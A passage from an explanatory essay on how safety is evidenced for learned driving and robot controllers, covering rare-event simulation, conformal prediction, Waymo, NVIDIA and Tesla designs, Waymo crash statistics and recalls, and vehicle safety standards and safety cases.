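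A related method, called splitting, works when the developer doesn't know in advance which situations cause crashes. The simulator saves runs that come unusually close to a crash and restarts many copies from that point, with different random events. If a crash requires six stages, each with a 10% chance of following from the one before, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Simulating 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in total, can give roughly the precision of 18 million ordinary runs.

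Both methods can support a claim of strength 3 about the simulated world. For real roads, importance sampling also needs an accurate measure of how often the dangerous events occur there. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common in a new city, so are the resulting crashes. The developer can correct the estimate after measuring the new frequency, but an estimate based on cut-ins still leaves out every crash that starts in another way. Splitting can also miss failures that happen suddenly, without a near miss first. Neither method corrects a simulator whose drivers brake more reliably than real ones.

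### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into a bound on the next run, without assuming anything about how the network works. The developer chooses a score that measures error, such as the furthest a robot's hand strays from its intended path, and records it for n runs. To cover the next run with probability 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

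(n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α at 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 2 cm, the next run has at least a 95% chance of straying by at most 2 cm. This holds if all 100 runs come from the same conditions, because the new run is then equally likely to take any position in the ranking and has at most a 5% chance of being among the five worst. The probability is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small.

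In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the score measures how far a robot's actions change when the camera moves. They calculate one score per run, which makes sense because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate tests. The result is a radius that should contain the change in actions with a chosen probability. Some tools in the verification competitions also use conformal prediction for networks too large for their exact methods.

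The assumption most likely to fail is that the next run resembles the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues draw camera movements from a fixed distribution, and their bound applies only to that distribution. If a technician remounts the camera at an angle that never occurred in the calibration runs, the guarantee no longer applies. Milder shifts weaken it gradually. For example, if no kind of situation becomes more than four times as common as before, a 5% chance of exceeding the radius can rise to at most about 20%.

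Conformal prediction also needs data. The next run's score will not exceed the highest of n earlier scores with probability n/(n + 1), so a bound that fails only one time in a million needs 999,999 runs. But for a bound that holds 95% of the time, a developer can recalibrate after every update with about a hundred runs, which is far easier than driving 275 million miles again.

### What strength of claim can each method support?

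Formal verification can reach strength 4, but so far only for small controllers with simple inputs, or for limited rules such as resistance to small changes in an image. Road testing can reach strength 3 for a policy of any size. It is practical for measuring common failures, but very slow for measuring deaths. Rare-event simulation can reach strength 3 for much rarer failures, but only for claims about failures in the simulator. Conformal prediction also reaches strength 3, usually at levels such as 95%, but it bounds a chosen score that may not measure harm.

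Combining proof with testing can be more useful than choosing one. Suppose an engineer proves that a braking system avoids the car ahead whenever the estimated distance is wrong by less than 2 metres. The proof starts from the distance estimate, so it doesn't need to define a car in terms of pixels. The engineer then compares the estimates with measured distances in 30,000 independent encounters and finds no error of 2 metres or more. By the 3/n rule, such errors occur in at most one encounter in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the same limit applies to collisions with the car ahead.

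As with a run-time filter, the proof would still hold after the driving policy was fine-tuned, but the 30,000 measurements might no longer apply. Even if they did, a car with ten such encounters a day could make a dangerous error about once every three years without exceeding the bound.

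## What do deployed vehicles and safety standards rely on?

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Their safety depends on trained models, run-time checks, simulation and road records, and developers differ in how much they rely on the trained models.

### Waymo's planner and its second opinion

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large "foundation model" that processes the scene in two ways. A fast encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and internal features. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, processes camera images to detect unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

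This model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo adapts it into three specialised teacher models and trains smaller models to copy them. The Driver plans paths, the Simulator creates virtual traffic, and the Critic looks for bad driving. Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties for its actions. When the Critic flags a mistake on a real road, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and tests the retrained Driver in simulation before releasing it.

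People's opinions play a small part in Waymo's published account. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists feedback from riders and communities as one way the company finds behaviour to improve. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether people rate paths to train the Critic, or how heavily the reward penalises a collision. The rater scores described earlier come from a research dataset, so they don't show how the Driver in the taxis learned.

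On the road, a separate validation layer checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This resembles Simplex, but Simplex needs a simple, verified component to take over, while Waymo describes its layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning.

A second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the validation layer misses one such path in 1,000. A dangerous path then gets through once every 10 million miles. But if both systems often rely on the same wrong estimate of a cyclist's position, the layer might miss one dangerous path in ten, and one would get through every 100,000 miles. In Waymo's design, the two systems are at least partly dependent, because the decoder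 that generates the paths also produces signals for checking them. The Critic also shares the Driver's foundation model, although Waymo presents the Critic as a way to stop the Driver "grading its own homework".

### Where NVIDIA and Tesla put the check

NVIDIA's driving software for production cars, introduced in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end network that does the core driving alongside a conventional stack that provides guardrails. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an evaluator that lets the learned model drive when confidence is high and otherwise hands over to the conventional stack. This is closer to Simplex than Waymo's design is, but the handover helps only if the evaluator detects when the learned model can't handle a situation.

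NVIDIA has been unusually open about its feedback training. The Alpamayo papers describe the rewards and the effect of each. But these results are for a research model used to train smaller ones, and they don't show how the network in a customer's car was tuned.

Other developers rely more on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and Tesla uses only cameras. In Tesla's consumer cars, the final check is the driver, who must watch the road and take over when necessary. People are not very good at this. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund, warns that drivers can lose focus because supervising such systems is monotonous, and that many trust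 the technology too much.

Tesla's drivers also generate a great many takeovers, the same signal that TrajHF used to find its training clips. But Tesla has described its training mostly in talks, without reward formulas and comparisons like those NVIDIA published. Outsiders can't tell from those talks whether Tesla uses takeovers as demonstrations, as penalties or only to find difficult scenes.

Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. His opinion deserves some weight because Waymo has tried such systems, but Waymo also competes with the companies that sell them, and he gave no crash rates to support his claim. Independent researchers can't easily calculate those rates because, according to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage.

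### How do Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
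|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo reports. The table's intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the comparison.

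Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US law requires, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo doesn't apply it to the figures for airbags and serious injuries.

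The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate in each area. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. It also differs by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

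Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. IIHS examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles, and judged from the descriptions which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. This method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it compares Waymo crashes that people would have reported with human drivers' crashes that people did report.

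Waymo also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so older cars explain little of the gap.

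This is strong evidence for a claim of strength 3 about injuries, but not yet about deaths, for which Waymo considers its mileage too small. Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation assumes that no deaths occur and that the system doesn't change, and Waymo pools data from many software releases.

The record also reflects the whole service, including the lidar, the detailed maps, the validation layer and the people who assist the cars remotely. It doesn't measure what reinforcement learning contributed, and it is even weaker evidence about a camera-only network with none of those supports.

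### School buses, floods and closed roads

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 recalled vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The report attributes the fault to the change in prediction and doesn't mention feedback training. It also doesn't mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether the layer lacked a rule for this situation or applied one wrongly.

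Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so, and checked with a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

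In November 2026, the regulator opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to determine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

In another recall, the car did detect the danger. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit recognised that floodwater ahead might be impassable, slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this problem. Similarly, OmniVLA's features contained information about approaching danger, but its movements did not reflect it.

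Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. After finding that its cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, it also restricted freeway driving while it developed new software, according to NHTSA. These restrictions are a useful fallback because they can take effect the same day without retraining the model, but they depend on knowing in advance where the danger is likely to be.

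Some cases are harder to classify as failures. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. An attentive human driver might also have hit the child, so the car should be judged on whether it was going slowly enough for a street with children, parked vehicles and a crossing guard. RSS requires this kind of caution where visibility is poor.

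NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. It opened the inquiry in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws while using the system, for example by running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes or fires. These counts aren't enough to compare the system's safety with Waymo's without the miles driven in similar conditions, and they don't establish that a training method was the cause.

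### What do the standards ask for?

Car developers use two main safety standards, which cover different sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a steering computer that fails. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. These ratings determine how rigorous the development process must be. A driverless car has no driver to regain control, which raises the requirements.

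ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, such as when a camera works but its network misses a cyclist at dusk. Waymo's response to floodwater seems to be such a case, since the recall report mentions no broken part. Developers have to search for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they haven't discovered.

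ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Developers following it set safety requirements for the AI component, justify their choice of data, and keep monitoring the component in use. For a model trained on human ratings, a good justification would cover what the raters were told, which hazards they could see, and how often they missed one. These details matter because a third of the participants in Pohl and colleagues' study chose a path that hit a cyclist.

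For industrial robots and their installation, ISO 10218:2025 takes an approach closer to the fenced arm discussed earlier. It relies on protective stops, guarded areas, monitored speeds and distances, and limits on contact force. A separate safety controller can enforce many of these whatever the policy commands, so a factory can use a VLA model without verifying it. The installer's risk assessment still has to find hazards that these controls don't prevent, such as the power bank on the stove. The standard doesn't cover robots in people's homes.

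International vehicle rules contain a few precise tests. UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid a vehicle that cuts in, provided the manoeuvre was visible for long enough and

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35

with speeds in metres per second and times in seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car must avoid a collision if it has more than 1.18 seconds.

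In January 2026, the responsible working party approved a draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving. The draft relies less on individual formulas and combines tests with audits of the developer's safety management, reports from vehicles in use and a safety case.

To follow these documents, a developer mainly has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. None of them requires a proof of how a neural network will behave.

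### Where does a preference-tuned planner fit in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is organised around a safety case. Koopman, whose analysis of RSS appears earlier, led its drafting. The standard lists what the argument must address but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

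Waymo's top-level safety claim is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down by hazard, sets acceptance criteria for each, and evaluates every new software release against those criteria before it carries passengers. Its crash record then serves as a check on whether the process works.

For a planner trained on preferences, as in DriveDPO, one branch of the argument might claim that the car rarely hits the vehicle ahead. A higher preference score would be weak evidence for this, because training was designed to raise that score. The earlier combination of a braking proof and measured distance errors would be much stronger evidence. This branch then doesn't have to rely on feedback training to show that the car is safe. Feedback training can still make the ride more comfortable and reduce how often the brakes have to intervene.

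A branch about school buses is harder, because a filter that only prevents collisions would let the car pass the bus whenever the road beside it is empty. The developer needs either an explicit rule in the run-time check, with evidence that the car recognises the bus's signals, or extensive tests of the planner around school buses. Either way, part of the safety claim depends on the trained model, or at least on its perception.

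After every update, developers then have to work out which branches need new evidence. The August 2025 release shows why this is hard. Waymo's engineers changed how the car predicts other vehicles, and this changed how long it waited for children to board. If they had repeated only the tests that seemed related to prediction, they could easily have missed the change in waiting time.

### Human drivers have no proof either

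Human drivers get a licence without proving that they are safe. The test lasts less than an hour, and the driver may later drive while tired, drunk or looking at a phone. In CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road-safety offices, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

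Delaying deployment can also lead to injuries. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) estimates that, at more than 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries about every eight days. If a regulator had required a proof covering every pedestrian in every kind of weather, those cars would not be on the road, and more people would have been hurt. This argument seems decisive to me for Waymo's present service, because a large reduction in measured injuries is worth more than a proof about a simplified model of the road.

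The average human driver is a fairly low standard, though, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has also compared its software with a tougher standard, an imagined driver who is sober and watching the hazard. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

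An operator can also use a record of safe driving to justify further driving, expanding in steps. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) discusses this practice, called confidence bootstrapping. It cites Bishop and colleagues, who argue that such confidence has a real chance of being misplaced and offer a method for limiting the risk. Larger steps risk more crashes. By the 3/n rule, 10 million miles without a serious crash are consistent with up to three such crashes in the next 10 million miles, but with up to 30 in the next 100 million.

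Those numbers will hold only if future driving resembles past driving. The results from Atlanta are somewhat reassuring, because Waymo's rate of injury crashes there was 86% below the human rate over its first 5.4 million miles. There is much less evidence on serious injuries. Waymo had none in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, but a car no safer than a human driver would have a 30% chance of the same result. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so there is almost no data on driving in it.

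Retraining can introduce a new fault that a software release spreads to thousands of cars within weeks, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car and most people's driving changes slowly. The safety record from 271 million earlier miles won't reveal the new fault. Even a perfect count of crashes would have missed the school-bus fault, because it caused no collisions. A developer needs to test each release before deployment, roll it out gradually and monitor for near misses and traffic violations, however good its past record is.

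Home robots have no comparable record. Suppose 1,000 identical robots each worked ten hours a day for a year without injuring anyone. Those 3.65 million hours would support an upper bound of about 0.8 injuries per million hours, provided the software stayed the same and the homes were typical. But there is no obvious human rate to compare it with. Police count car crashes and governments estimate miles driven, but nobody keeps similar statistics on how often people burn someone while carrying hot soup.
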